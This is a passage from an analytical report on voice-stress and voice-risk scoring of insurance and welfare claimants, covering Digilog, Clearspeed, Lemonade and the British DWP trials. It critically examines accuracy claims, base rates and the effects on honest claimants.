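The harm to honest callers also depends on whether the insurer acts on the flags. An insurer could announce the software and never switch it on, which would deter people just as well and produce no false flags. Few insurers would want to defend this in public, but it is the most humane way to use software whose only value comes from people's belief in it. Acting on the flags adds the danger that people will trust the software over their own memory. In the false confessions linked to voice stress analysis, according to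 Damphousse and colleagues, suspects usually reasoned that they must have forgotten the crime. Similarly, a claimant who is told that the software flagged her account of a stolen necklace could start to doubt that she ever owned it.

Deterrence may not last either. The National Institute of Justice asked whether it would fade as word spread about the software's accuracy. People who repeatedly make false claims are the most likely to find out. At a sensitivity of 15%, someone who made ten false claims, each depending on one scored answer, would expect eight or nine to go through without a flag. Ordinary callers could go on believing in the software for much longer. Some participants in bogus pipeline experiments refused to accept that the machine was fake even after the researchers told them. Over time, the deterrent would work mainly on nervous or occasional claimants and hardly at all on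 practised fraudsters.

An insurer that relies on its software to deter fraud has a reason not to test it, or not to publish the results. It could avoid this conflict by telling callers that it checks a random one in 20 claims against receipts and bank records, and then doing so. The warning would be true, and experienced fraudsters who learned to ignore it would sometimes be caught. The checks would also show how common fraud is among claims that nobody suspects.

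## Voice scoring in insurance

British insurers began analysing claimants' voices in 2001, mostly to catch people who falsely reported their cars stolen. A stolen car leaves an insurer little to inspect, so the claim depends on the policyholder's account. Highway, then the country's eighth-largest motor insurer, publicised its voice-analysis machine in the hope of discouraging false claims. Highway promised not to refuse a claim on the machine's result alone, according to The Irish Times' *Insurer to use lie-detection test*.

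The main supplier was Digilog, a Buckinghamshire company. Insurance Times, a trade magazine, listed Admiral, Allianz Cornhill, Cox, HBOS, Highway and Royal & Sun Alliance among the insurers that had piloted Digilog's system. Katie Puckett surveyed the trade for the magazine in about 2009 and counted 14 insurance customers, some supplied through Teceris, a division of the outsourcing company Capita. She makes the common mistake of describing the software as reading microtremors. VRA ran on LVA, which does not look for tremor.

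### How the calls ran

By Puckett's account, esure used VRA on 5% to 10% of its claims, generally for cars that thieves had burnt out or never returned. The software took its baseline from the first three or four minutes of the call. Staff asked for the caller's name and then its spelling, reasoning that nobody can lie about how a word is spelt. They then had the caller tell the story of the theft forwards, backwards and from the middle. If an answer showed high stress, they asked more about that subject.

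The councils' script, by contrast, kept officers from pursuing a flagged answer. Esure's method gave the insurer a better chance of finding a contradiction it could check, but made the score harder to interpret. Telling a story backwards takes much more effort than spelling one's own name, even when the story is true, so software that compares the two should register more "thinking" from honest callers too.

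Some insurers told callers that software was analysing their voices, according to a broker's 2006 article on Stamma's website. Other people learned of it from the press. The personal finance site lovemoney told readers in *How Lie Detectors Test Claimants* that a caller with no high-risk readings was "practically certain" to be telling the truth. At the Oklahoma jail's rates, the absence of a flag is almost no evidence that a caller is honest. Such publicity still helped insurers, since readers who believed it had more reason to be honest.

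### Withdrawn claims and faster payment

In 2003 Admiral said that a quarter of claims for stolen vehicles had been withdrawn since it began using voice-scoring software that May, according to Insurance Times. Another report in the magazine put the figure at about 20%. Neither report gives the withdrawal rate before the software arrived, so it is unclear how many of the withdrawals the software caused.

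Highway told The Independent that its detection rate had risen by 20% in 18 months. Insurance Post's *Highway hails voice analysis success* reports that the company later claimed to have saved £2.6 million and extended the software to accident claims. The supplier said in Insurance Times' *Trials show lie detectors can halve motor theft claim costs, says Digilog* that Highway was sending out loss adjusters, who investigate claims in person, about half as often.

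Interviewers who used no software reported a larger gain than Highway's. TCF Corporate employed 40 people, including experts in linguistics and human behaviour, to question claimants for RSA (as Royal & Sun Alliance became known) and other insurers. It told Puckett that it had detected fraud in 11.25% of motor claims in 2007 and 18.6% in 2008, a rise of nearly two-thirds. Insurers chose which claims to send to TCF and may have chosen differently in the second year, so the comparison with Highway is only a rough one. But if TCF had installed voice software at the start of 2008, the software would have appeared very effective.

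Provident, which had used Digilog's software since 2005, gave Puckett the fullest figures. It screened every claim and sent 30% on for closer vetting, after which it paid 40% immediately. It had refused 12,000 claims worth £6 million, and its refusal rate had risen from 9% to 29%.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If Provident paid 40% of the closely vetted claims at once, only 18% of all claims were left to refuse at that stage, well short of the reported 29%. Provident's claims director measured success by the number of high-risk callers who gave up or never rang back, so the company may have counted abandoned claims as refusals. The average refused claim was worth £500, far less than most cars, which suggests that most refusals had little to do with car theft.

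The claim of faster payment is easier to believe. Provident had previously waited a month for an outside investigator to set up a four-hour interview at the customer's home, and a telephone call is bound to be quicker. Richard Sheridan of Teceris said the software itself could validate a claim in seven or eight minutes, while a complicated cognitive interview might take 20. That would be an advantage if passing the software's check were good evidence that a claim was honest. Otherwise an insurer could save the same time by asking fewer questions.

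### Why some insurers gave it up

Insurers publicised their pilots but seldom explained why they ended them, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Puckett found that some insurers credited the software with saving millions of pounds, while others said their own staff had done better. RSA, which ran one of the early pilots, was by then relying on trained interviewers. Its counter-fraud manager said some claimants asked for time to think and then said they had found the missing items. Around the same time, Eriksson and Lacerda's criticism of the technology was reaching the British insurance press.

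Insurers also faced a legal risk. Insurance Post's *Lie detectors* carried a warning that they might have to pay claims they had refused as fraudulent, because they were relying too heavily on the software and not investigating further. This is hard to reconcile with the industry's assurances that a voice score only ever prompted further enquiries.

Cost probably mattered as well. Manjit Rana, who sells the newer technology for Clearspeed, told Insurance Times that the older technology needed specialist operators and interviews of up to 40 minutes. The insurers that persisted, such as esure and Provident, had trained their own teams and so had already paid much of that cost. In 2024 the law firm Clyde & Co described voice stress analysis as "much heralded in the early 2000s" in *How developments in AI are impacting claims fraud*.

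### Lemonade's "non-verbal cues"

In May 2021 the American insurer Lemonade caused an outcry by making a similar claim about video. The company has customers record a video on their phones to explain what happened. It tweeted that its AI analysed these videos for fraud and could pick up "non-verbal cues" that traditional insurers could not, according to Finextra's *After awful AI tweets, Lemonade says it doesn't use phrenology*.

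A critic quoted by Gizmodo Australia asked people to imagine an autistic claimant having to police their speech patterns when their home had just burned down. AI experts told the news site Vice that emotion-recognition systems were unreliable and biased, according to Claims Journal (2021).

Lemonade deleted the thread two days after posting it, as Vanian (2021) reported in *Insurance firm Lemonade backtracks on claims it uses A.I*. The company said that it did not use emotion recognition and that AI never rejected a claim. PropertyCasualty360's *Lemonade's tweet causes uproar over its use of AI* (2021) quotes its explanation that "non-verbal cues" was a bad choice of words for facial recognition, which it used to detect when one person filed claims under several identities.

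If that is accurate, Lemonade was checking customers' identities rather than judging their honesty, and the critics were attacking something it did not do. But in its tweet Lemonade appeared to promise that it could detect signs of fraud that are not in the customer's words, which sellers of voice scoring have offered insurers for two decades. Because the tweet was public, Lemonade's customers could see it and object.

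### Clearspeed's automated questions

The best-known seller to insurers today is Clearspeed, founded in California in 2016 as AC Global Risk. According to Lemoine (2026) in *Military.com*, its chief executive, Alex Martin, started it after an insider attack in Afghanistan, and American special forces paid for its first screening programmes. In 2018 *The Intercept* described the company's ten-minute interview, which sorted people into low, average, potential and high risk. The company was then proposing it for refugees and visa applicants, and it now sells a shorter version to insurers.

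1. The insurer and Clearspeed agree on three to five yes-or-no questions about the claim.
2. An automated system asks them by telephone or over the web, with no person on the line.
3. The software analyses the sound of each "yes" or "no" and, Clearspeed says, ignores which of the two it was.
4. The insurer receives a rating for each question, either minimal or elevated risk, within seconds.
5. Staff can then pay the low-risk claims quickly and review the others.

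*Methods and systems for audio sample quality control* (Kane, 2022), a patent granted to the company, covers a stage between the second and third of these steps. The system checks whether each answer is missing, too quiet, too loud, too fast, too slow or too noisy. In one example, a voice has to peak between −35 and −10 decibels, with background noise below −50. If an answer fails, the system explains the problem and asks again. After a set number of failures, it ends the interview.

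This is a sensible precaution, and neither the councils' nor the jail's equipment had anything like it, but it could also shut out some honest callers. The patent gives the example of telling people who take too long to answer immediately after the tone, which someone who stammers may be unable to do. Clearspeed may handle such callers differently, since a patent describes options rather than a finished product. The patent doesn't disclose which features of the voice the company scores.

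The answers are very short. Scott Moore, Clearspeed's chief revenue officer, says the system needs only 300 milliseconds of speech (Lemoine, 2026, *Winners' Circle Podcast with CRO Scott Moore*). A typical man's vocal folds open and close about 36 times in that period, which may be enough to estimate pitch and loudness. A single syllable contains no pauses between words, no "ums" and no speech rate, though the software could still measure the delay before the answer. The loss may not matter much, because in *Cues to Deception* pitch differed slightly but reliably between liars and truth-tellers, while speech rate and pauses did not. In the more recent recordings of board games, however, pauses and "ums" were the better cues.

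Clearspeed also seems to have dropped calibration. According to the *Insurance Times* report on Rana's product, callers are no longer asked a series of baseline questions, so the software would have to judge a stranger's "no" without knowing how that person normally sounds. The company says it looks for "universal" vocal characteristics that do not depend on language, accent, age or sex, but many measures of the voice do depend on them. A typical woman's pitch is about two-thirds higher than a typical man's, and stress raises pitch in some people but hardly changes it in others. A universal sign of risk would therefore be an important scientific discovery, and outside researchers would need to examine the evidence before accepting it.

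Clearspeed's clients include Allianz UK, the insurer Seguros El Roble and the workers' compensation insurer Pinnacol Assurance. PwC UK has formed an alliance with the company to fight fraud. Clearspeed also offers the questionnaire for people applying for life insurance (*Simplify the Path for Life Underwriting Applicants, Not Fraud*). The company has raised $110 million, according to Fox Business, and told investors and customers in February 2026 that its recurring revenue had doubled in a year (Lemoine, company announcement).

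Rana says insurers see a return of 70 to 80 times their investment, and Clearspeed reports a first-year return of 31 times for Seguros El Roble. Both figures depend on what the insurer counts as a saving, and neither comes with a calculation. Clearspeed also reports that Pinnacol had three times as many people respond, which may be useful but doesn't show whether the ratings were right.

Martin told Deutsche Bank that people are asked for consent before an interview. People answering an automated questionnaire know that it is taking place, but whether they know that the software is judging their voice and ignoring their answers depends on how the insurer words the consent request.

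### Allianz and the £92.6 million

Allianz announced its partnership with Clearspeed in April 2024, some 20 years after its British predecessor, Allianz Cornhill, piloted Digilog's system. The partnership began with home insurance claims, and Allianz planned to add motor claims. Ben Fletcher, Allianz's director of financial crime at the time, told *Insurance Times* that Clearspeed's system let the company pay some customers faster. He also said it had raised the number of claims that gave cause for concern, as an extra system for flagging claims nearly always will.

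In the first half of 2025, Allianz UK detected more than 15,800 cases of fraud worth £92.6 million, up 34% from £68.9 million a year earlier. Fox Business reported that executives described Clearspeed's technology as central to the company's fraud detection strategy. Clearspeed's *Insurance Post* summary, based on an interview with Allianz's chief claims officer, Matt Cox, gives the total alongside an explanation of how Clearspeed's questions work in the insurer's claims process. A reader could easily conclude that voice analysis caught the full £92.6 million.

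None of these reports attributes a specific sum to voice analytics, but the make-up of the £92.6 million total suggests that its share was modest. The total covers commercial and specialty insurance as well as personal policies. Fletcher linked the increase to application fraud, in which people lie to get a policy or pay less for it, according to Insurance Post's *Allianz UK uncovers £93m in insurance fraud*. Insurance Times reported that Allianz also named ghost brokers, criminals who sell worthless or doctored policies, as a growing source. Questioning people about home claims would not normally expose either kind of fraud. Insurance Age's *Allianz uncovers £93m in fraud in first half of 2025* lists voice analytics as one of several techniques, alongside machine-learning models and work with brokers.

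Fletcher had earlier said that Allianz was using Clearspeed against opportunistic fraud by its own customers, presumably including those who add a laptop to a genuine burglary claim. Even a figure for only those cases would reflect what investigators found after a flag, not how often the flags were right.

Cox also justified voice scoring as a way to create a "hostile environment" for fraud. Such a deterrent can work without accurate scores, provided that customers know about it.

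### The 97 per cent and the 715 recruits

Clearspeed's claim to accuracy rests mainly on one exercise. In 2018 US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which was training Afghan commandos, needed to find recruits who might attack American troops. Its best evidence came from comparing recruits' DNA with that of known bomb-makers and from examining their phones. This took up to two weeks, during which the recruits trained with live ammunition. Clearspeed questioned 715 of them in Dari and Pashto in 20 hours.

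Clearspeed reports that its system identified every recruit whom the existing process had marked as a risk, plus eight whom that process had missed and who were later confirmed as high risk. It says another three deserted after learning that the system had flagged them. It reports an accuracy rate of more than 97% with no false negatives, meaning that the system cleared nobody dangerous.

Neither Clearspeed nor the command seems to have published the evaluation. Clearspeed's defence page, *Trust Dominance*, gives only "SOCOM" as the source for the figure. *United States Special Operations Command strengthens insider threat screening with Clearspeed Verbal*, on a case-study website, puts the accuracy for the same exercise at over 95%. The company's own account omits how many recruits it flagged, how many of those were harmless, how anyone confirmed the eight and what checks the cleared men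 went through.

Those omissions matter because nearly all the recruits were presumably harmless. Suppose the existing process had marked ten men as risks. Adding the eight and the three would make 21 dangerous men among 715. Accuracy above 97% allows at most 21 mistakes, all of them false alarms if there were no false negatives.

| Rule | Dangerous men flagged, of 21 | Harmless men flagged, of 694 | Accuracy |
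|---|---|---|---|
| Clearspeed, on these assumptions | 21 | up to 21 | at least 97.1% |
| Clear everybody | 0 | 0 | 97.1% |

The first rule would be far more useful to an army than a rule that clears everybody, even if half its flags were wrong, but the headline figure does not show the difference between them. The first rule's value depends on the claim of no false negatives, which has the weakest support. Establishing that claim would have required finding out the truth about every man Clearspeed cleared. The existing process could not do this, since by Clearspeed's own account it had missed at least eight dangerous men. An infiltrator whom both methods missed would count as a correct result.

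The three desertions are also poor evidence. A man who learns that a foreign army's machine has marked him as a threat has good reason to run, even if he is loyal. Clearspeed says only that the desertions indicate the "potential" that the men were high risk.

The best evidence in the account is that Clearspeed flagged every man the existing process had marked, because that process used DNA and phone records, which do not depend on the voice. This would be persuasive if Clearspeed rated the men without knowing those results and flagged few others. But if the existing process had marked only ten men, a system that misses a quarter of dangerous recruits would still have had about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging all ten.

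Even a successful screening of recruits would be weak evidence about home insurance. Foreign soldiers questioned the recruits during a war, about matters for which they could lose their freedom. A policyholder who exaggerates the price of a watch risks much less. And if only 1% of claims were false, most of the callers flagged would be honest, even if the ratings were right about 97% of honest callers and 97% of dishonest ones.

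Sellers of voice analysis have quoted such figures before. *More deceptive statements about Voice Stress Analysis*, a 2014 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traced a claim that the CVSA was more than 95% accurate to a paper that reported no false positives, in a journal whose existence the blog could not confirm. Clearspeed gives better support for its claim. It names the client and quotes an American commanding officer who praised the system for finding risks that his side had missed, but insurers still have no study to read.

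### If it is not stress or deception, what is it?

In 2025, Ng-See-Quan set out Clearspeed's position that its product detects neither stress nor deception. Moore's podcast interview the following March described the same product as measuring a neurophysiological response, "essentially a 'fight or flight' signal", to decide whether someone's answers can be trusted. Fight or flight is arousal in response to a threat, which most people would call stress. Deciding whether answers can be trusted is also hard to distinguish from judging whether they are true.

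Rana compares the system to an airport metal detector, which shows that a passenger is carrying metal but not whether it is a pen or a knife. Anyone can check a metal detector's result by asking the passenger to empty their pockets, but no one can check a voice result in the same way until Clearspeed says what its system detects in the voice.

If Clearspeed's product detects arousal, it should also flag honest customers who are frightened of losing the money, and the company could find out how often by testing truthful people with a lot at stake. If it detects a reaction to lying, it is a lie detector, and the company can test it as one. It could also detect a pattern that happened to accompany bad outcomes in the "proprietary data set" that Clearspeed says it has built over a decade. In that case, its validity would depend on who was in the data and how the company learned which of them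 were risks.

Clearspeed says it built its AI by encoding the "visual and audio intelligence" of its human experts in software. The word "visual" suggests that the experts looked at pictures of the sound, perhaps much as CVSA examiners read charts, though the company does not describe these pictures. Software trained to reproduce experts' judgements can be faster and more consistent than the experts, but it will also reproduce any mistakes they regularly made, so the experts' accuracy needs testing first.

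In 2018 The Intercept asked outside specialists about the claims made by Clearspeed, then called AC Global Risk. Alex Todorov, a Princeton psychologist, found it perfectly plausible that the system detected some information in the voice, but doubted that this information clearly identified the people the company called risky. Björn Schuller, who organises the field's main competitions, said that nobody could detect lying from the voice with more than 70% accuracy, which he said was about what an average person manages. In experiments, people average 54%. Schuller also co-founded a voice analytics company, so he has a commercial interest. Clearspeed did not answer The Intercept's questions and had published no white papers on its method. No independent test of the product appears to have been published since.

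### Other products on the market

Some sellers still rely on older theories. Resellers such as ADO-Tech offer Nemesysco's LVA for insurance and fraud detection. In its *Scientific Methodology*, Oravys says that "micro-tremor patterns" accompany deception, and cites *Cues to Deception*, which found only slight differences between the voices of liars and truth-tellers. Oravys also says it can tell acted speech from genuine speech. It trained its model on CREMA-D, which contains clips recorded by actors, and VoxPopuli, which contains speeches in the European Parliament. A model could separate those two collections by room acoustics, without detecting acting. Oravys does warn that no lie detector is completely accurate and that culture affects how people sound.

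Much of what insurers now buy as "voice analytics" analyses what callers say rather than how they sound. Actuarial Post's *Unlock value through conversational intelligence* describes software, promoted by the reinsurer Swiss Re, that turns call-centre audio into structured data and looks for possible fraud in it. In early 2024 the loss adjuster Sedgwick piloted a system that transcribes calls and uses AI to check the text for worrying answers. Such a system would work just as well on a typed statement, so it is not voice scoring, and an investigator can at least read the sentence that caused the flag.

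Ian Carman, Sedgwick's head of forensic services, told *Insurance Times* that the key to the technology was that the customer does not know it is happening. He also said that when the system and his staff assessed the same group of claims, some of which the staff already knew to be fraudulent, the system identified twice as many. The extra claims may be frauds the staff missed or honest claims the system misread, and Sedgwick could find out only by investigating them.

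## Voice scoring in welfare

Between 2007 and 2010, the British government tried VRA on welfare claims and checked some of the claims that VRA cleared. Insurers seldom do this, so the British trials are probably the best public evidence of how voice scoring performs on real callers with money at stake.

The Labour government had promised in 2005 to test the technology, which motor insurers were already using. John Hutton, then Work and Pensions Secretary, announced the first trial in April 2007. According to The Register's *UK Gov deploys lie detectors on benefits claims* (2007), he wanted to speed up claims for "the honest majority" as well as weed out cheats. The government also said that nervousness would not trigger a flag, because the software would compare each caller's voice with their normal voice at the start of the call (4NI, *Benefit fraudsters face lie detector tests*, 2007).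 But this calibration cannot allow for nerves that begin when the questions turn to money.

The outsourcing company Capita supplied the system and trained the officers. In some areas its own staff made the calls.

### The callers and the notice

Most of the trials covered housing benefit and council tax benefit, which helped people on low incomes with their rent and local tax. In the four areas that Adams and colleagues studied, officers first read the claimant's paper form and decided whether a call was suitable. They left out complicated claims, including those from students, self-employed people and anyone renting from a friend or relative. They also tried to leave out people who were very elderly or had a learning disability or mental health problem. During a call, officers could drop anyone whose poor English, strong accent or speech impediment seemed to be interfering with the software.

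The exclusions spared some people an unsuitable test but kept them off the fast track, which some members of the public thought unfair. They also limited the trials' results to callers whom officers expected the system to handle. The screening was imperfect, and several of the claimants Adams and colleagues later interviewed were elderly or had anxiety or depression.

Each call opened with a notice that calls were "recorded and analysed using techniques and technology for the purpose of fraud prevention", among other things, but the notice did not mention the caller's voice. Lambeth council, in south London, had seemed to plan a clearer notice. The Register's *London council to use lie detectors to finger benefit cheats* (2007) reported that the council would tell all callers about the scan before asking them 19 questions.

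During the scripted questions that followed, the officer listened for suspicious "behaviours", such as long pauses and evasive replies, and for the software's beeps. Capita's staff originally needed at least six behaviours and three beeps to rate a claimant high risk. They later relied more on their own judgement, for instance when several signs came up on the same subject, so two officers could rate the same call differently.

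Councils handled high-risk ratings differently. In Barking and Dagenham, claimants had 24 hours to ring back for a second, freer interview. If they did not, the council wrote to offer another chance and then cancelled the claim. Cancelling claims this way will remove some honest claimants as well as dishonest ones. Coventry gave people five days. Doncaster dropped second interviews after three months because they were finding little, and sent officers to claimants' homes instead.

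### The first phase

Harrow council, in north-west London, began using voice risk analysis (VRA) in May 2007, and six other councils followed later that year. A jobcentre also tried VRA on people claiming unemployment benefit. The NZ Herald reported that Harrow had caught 126 cheats and saved £110,000 after three months, and that a DWP spokesman said the department wanted the technology in use across Britain as soon as possible.

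The results for the phase as a whole were less impressive. VRA beat chance at three of seven sites. At the jobcentre, checks confirmed 37% of the high-risk ratings. How useful that figure is depends on what share of the people VRA cleared also had something wrong with their claims. The jobcentre did not take part in the second phase.

IT Pro's *Lie detectors to combat benefit fraud* reports that in 2008 DWP called the early results positive and offered councils £1.5 million for further trials. By 2009 the press was describing the same results as too varied to support a conclusion, according to IT Pro's *Is voice risk analysis a sound investment?*.

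The most detailed figures come from *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities*, a post on the blog Ministry of Truth. Its writer is plainly hostile to the software, but the counts are DWP's own, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They do not match what newspapers had reported. Lambeth had supposedly caught nearly 400 fraudsters in the first phase, but officers confirmed overpayments to 192 claimants, only 29 of whom VRA had rated high risk. Harrow had reported 126 cheats in its first three months, but it had 90 confirmed overpayments across both phases, of which VRA had flagged 16.

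Harrow's reported savings had also grown to £420,000 by May 2008. The council reached that figure by assuming that 132 people who refused to complete the voice assessment would otherwise have cheated. It assumed the same of 500 people whom VRA had rated low risk but who reported a change in their circumstances, as honest claimants are supposed to do.

By March 2009 newspapers were again reporting £110,000. Ministry of Truth treats this as a sign that the council had been overclaiming. But £110,000 was also Harrow's figure for the first three months, so a journalist may have repeated an old number.

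### The second phase

The second phase began in late 2008 and ran for about a year. It involved 24 councils, and 23 reported results, according to a Register article quoted in *Lie detectors abandoned*. DWP published its evaluation, *The application of Voice Risk Analysis within the Benefits System*, in November 2010. The table uses the results that Ministry of Truth quotes from the evaluation.

| Type of call | Trials | Strong positive result | Weak positive result | Neither |
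|---|---|---|---|---|
| New claims | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reviews of existing claims | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Changes in circumstances | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 23 | 5 | 10 | 8 |

The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats* reported that only five of the 23 trials were a success, which leaves out the weak positive results. If "positive" meant better than chance at the usual 5% significance level, a system that didn't work would have produced about one positive result in 23 trials, but there were 15. The procedure as a whole probably picked out claims that were more likely to be wrong, though it did so strongly in only a few places. A department that pays benefits nationally needs a system that works in most places.

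The first phase of the trials cost £460,000 and the second £1.7 million, or £2.16 million in total. Some news stories give £1.5 million, which is the money offered to councils for the second phase and presumably part of the £1.7 million. The evaluation covered about 45,000 calls, so the trials cost roughly £48 per call, though a permanent system would not have had all the same start-up costs. A DWP spokeswoman said the technology was not very good value for money.

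The department decided the evidence was "not compelling enough" to recommend VRA for its own use. It added that any such system would need continuing independent monitoring, and that the trials had not examined the voice technology separately from the rest of the procedure. It left open whether VRA might work elsewhere. By late 2011 DWP was not using VRA to assess any benefit (Department for Work and Pensions, *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011*, 2011).

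### What the 51% and the 78% measure

*Ministry of Truth* gives VRA a combined "sensitivity" of 51% and "specificity" of 78%. If those labels were correct, VRA would have flagged about half of all incorrect claims, but it flagged only 15% of the confirmed overpayments in Lambeth and 18% in Harrow.

The labels appear to be wrong, because the post's explanations of the figures describe predictive values. It explains the 51% by saying that about one in two high-risk claimants proved honest, and the 78% by saying that just over one in five low-risk claimants had given false information. The worst council's result also fits this reading. Its "sensitivity" was between 10% and 15%, and according to the post, as many as nine in ten high-risk claimants in the worst areas were genuine.

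Estimating the real sensitivity requires the number of claims in each group. In the second phase, officers investigated 1,634 high-risk claims and left another 1,390 unchecked, for a total of 3,024. If the 45,000 calls in the evaluation were all from that phase, about 42,000 led to low-risk ratings. Applying the 51% and the 78% gives these estimates:

| Rating | Overpaid | Not overpaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
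| High risk | 1,542 | 1,482 | 3,024 |
| Low risk | 9,240 | 32,760 | 42,000 |

- Sensitivity: 1,542 ÷ (1,542 + 9,240) = 14%
- Specificity: 32,760 ÷ (32,760 + 1,482) = 96%

On these numbers, VRA missed six in seven of the overpaid claims. The 14% sensitivity is only approximate. Ministry of Truth says officers checked about 5,600 low-risk claims, just under 10% of all low-risk claims, which would put the total above 56,000. With a total of 57,000, the sensitivity would be 11%.

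The 1,390 unchecked claims create a larger uncertainty. Council staff told the blogger that they had skipped many of them because the claimant was obviously genuine, whatever the system indicated. Many were elderly people on fixed incomes. If all 1,390 were genuine, then only 833 of the 3,024 high-risk claims were wrong. That is 28%, not much higher than the 22% among the claims that VRA cleared. The true figure probably lies between 28% and 51%, so a high-risk rating may have been quite informative or almost meaningless.

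The 22% of checked low-risk claims that turned out to be overpaid mattered more to councils, because they wanted to pay low-risk claims quickly without asking for documents. Some of these claimants must have been honest. Councils chose claims for review partly because they expected the claimant's circumstances to have changed, and many people forget to report a small rise in a partner's wages. About one in 19 of the investigated high-risk claimants, or roughly 86 people, were receiving too little, presumably not because they had lied.

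The data also have gaps. DWP's figures show 297 VRA calls in Windsor and Maidenhead over the whole trial, but the council told the blogger it had made 403 in the first six months. When Ministry of Truth asked all 24 councils for their performance data in 2009, while the trials were running, only two supplied it.

### Why high-risk claims were wrong more often

At face value, claims rated high-risk were more than twice as likely to be overpaid as those rated low-risk. This does not show that the software detected anything, because no group of claimants went through the same call without it. The officers had the claim form and a detailed list of questions, knew the benefits system, and could hear callers hesitate. Any of these could have helped them identify the overpaid claims.

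The blog Ministry of Truth argued in 2009 that the trials needed two more groups, one with the software alone and one with the questioning alone. In response to a request from the blog, DWP said that no research existed on VRA for benefit claims, and that the system combined the software with "intelligent questioning" and a redesigned process. Testing the whole package is reasonable if that is what the department would be buying, but the trials could not show whether a cheaper package without the software would get the same results.

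Coventry and Doncaster councils sent officers to visit high-risk claimants at home without telling the officers what had happened on the call, in case an officer who expected a problem was more likely to find one. The councils also checked 5% of the claims they had fast-tracked. These checks made the outcomes more trustworthy, but they could not show whether the beep, the script or the judgement of the officer on the call had led to the high-risk rating.

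The officers ranked the beeps last among the four parts of the procedure, behind the telephone, the script and their own reading of the caller's behaviour. A Coventry officer told Adams and colleagues that the software beeped at the officer's own voice, the wind, the television, coughs and sneezes. Noise raises LVA's counts, so this is to be expected. A beep sometimes made the officer listen harder, but the officer spent half the time wondering what had caused it. If beeps help by making officers pay attention, beeps at random intervals would help too.

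Officers were more enthusiastic about the script, especially its final question, which asked whether the claimant wanted to change anything. When asked this, one claimant remembered another £10,000. But officers complained that the script asked three times in a row who lived in the home, and some reworded questions or changed their order. A few said that reading it all day made them lose concentration.

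One of DWP's own success stories, published in a supplement to its housing benefit newsletter, came from overhearing a customer on hold, not from voice analysis. The customer told someone nearby that the housing office was checking the claim and asked what to say, and was later heard admitting to living as a couple with the supposed landlord.

Ministry of Truth argues that Capita had a commercial reason to sell the script and the software together. A council could write its own script from published research on interviewing, but only Capita had the right to use the software in the British public sector. Capita may also have believed that both worked. Council staff told the blogger that Capita blamed them for the poor results. Officers made the final judgement, so Capita may be partly right, but a system that depends so heavily on who operates it is difficult to use nationwide.

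### What claimants noticed

Adams and colleagues interviewed 43 people who had been through a VRA call, most of them without knowing it. When the interviewers read them the notice, about half remembered something like it, but many had taken it for a standard message about confidentiality or staff training. Members of the public who heard it in discussion groups reacted similarly, and one said they were bored after the first part. Even after a full explanation, some people confused VRA with technology that recognises who is speaking.

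The announcement itself therefore probably did not frighten many callers into telling the truth. A Capita employee could remember only five people in three years mentioning a lie detector. Publicity might have had more effect. In Basildon, where the council explained the process in the local paper, callers asked more questions and complained more, but staff did not think that more of them refused the call.

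Several claimants said they would have been anxious if they had understood what was happening. Adams and colleagues note that this could be an argument against explaining the process fully. But people can only object to a test, or ask for another way to claim, if they know about it. Both claimants and members of the public insisted that people should still be able to claim by post or face to face. One man with depression and anxiety knew about the test because the council had invited him by letter. He took part in the hope of a quicker decision and felt nervous throughout, although his claim was genuine.

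The interviews leave out the people most likely to have had a bad experience. All 43 interviewees had been rated low risk. The researchers could not obtain a sample of honest claimants whom VRA had rated high risk, or of people who dropped out after hearing the notice. Their finding that nobody would be put off claiming altogether therefore applies only to people rated low risk.

Officers thought the main benefit was speed. In Aberdeen the fastest claim took 23 minutes from the start of the call to the final decision, compared with the six to eight weeks it could take before. Few claimants noticed an improvement, because they still had to complete the long paper form and most had also sent in documents. The time saved came from phoning people instead of waiting for paperwork. In Coventry, benefit officers outside the trial also began phoning claimants to settle queries, without any voice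 software.

### Councils that carried on

DWP's decision did not bind councils. Chris Grayling, a minister in the new coalition government, told them they could continue to use VRA, according to Local Government Lawyer. Several applied it to the single person discount, which takes 25% off the council tax bill of an adult living alone.

In 2012 Southwark, in south London, reported finding nearly 4,000 false claims for the single-person discount and saving £1.4 million (HuffPost, repeating figures from the Southwark News). Ministry of Truth noted that the borough had just under 40,000 single-person households, so about one discount in ten would have had to be false. The saving averages £350 a claim, close to a full year's discount on a fairly expensive home in the borough, so it may include discounts from earlier years.

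The council's figures also do not separate the voice analysis from the rest of the review. Capita said it used VRA on discount claims only after earlier stages had suggested that more than one adult lived at the address. If so, the earlier stages may have found many of the 4,000 cases. Benefits and Work's *Capita lie detector tests on claimants* quotes the company as calling VRA a "useful additional tool" that it did not use in isolation. Harrow, the first council to try VRA, said at the time that it had stopped using the technology three years earlier.

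Capita had in effect reversed how VRA was used in the trials, where officers mostly reserved it for simple claims they expected to be genuine. A flag on a suspicious household is more likely to be right, but a council that already has evidence of a second adult should probably check the address whether or not VRA flags the call.

Fiona Ferguson, who led the Conservative group on Cornwall Council, resigned from the cabinet in January 2013 after the council decided to hire Capita for the same purpose, citing a "fundamental ethical objection". *UK politician slams 'lie detector' fraud tests* (Lawless, 2013) quotes her concern for the "vast majority of honest claimants". The council expected the contract to save many times its cost of about £50,000, according to HuffPost's *Cornwall Council 'Lie Detector' Claims Sparks Row*. At Southwark's average of £350 per discount, it would have had to stop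 about 143 false discounts to break even. That seems achievable, but a council could also stop some false discounts by writing to households to ask whether they still qualify.

In 2014 the trade-union-funded campaign group False Economy sent freedom of information requests to more than 200 councils. Public Sector Executive's *Councils still using 'controversial' lie-detector technology* (2014) reported that 24 had been using VRA. Left Foot Forward's *Three things you should know about benefit fraud lie detector tests* (2014) describes the 24 more carefully, as councils that had used the software or were considering it, so the number still using it was probably lower.

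Peter Fleming of the Local Government Association, which represents councils, told reporters that VRA was one of several methods for finding cases that needed closer scrutiny, and that councils would not prosecute anyone on its results alone (The Independent's *Councils spend millions on controversial 'pseudo-science' lie-detector tests*). His statement addresses the fear of wrongful prosecution, but does not explain why councils needed VRA to choose which households to scrutinise when the government's own trials had not shown it to be reliable for that purpose.

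Meanwhile DWP had found another way to fast-track simple claims. From April 2012 it let any council use risk-based verification, which gives each claim a rating that determines how much proof the claimant must provide, as the department's *Local Authority Insight Survey* describes. A council can base the rating on facts about the claim, without phoning anyone.

### Clearspeed and American benefits

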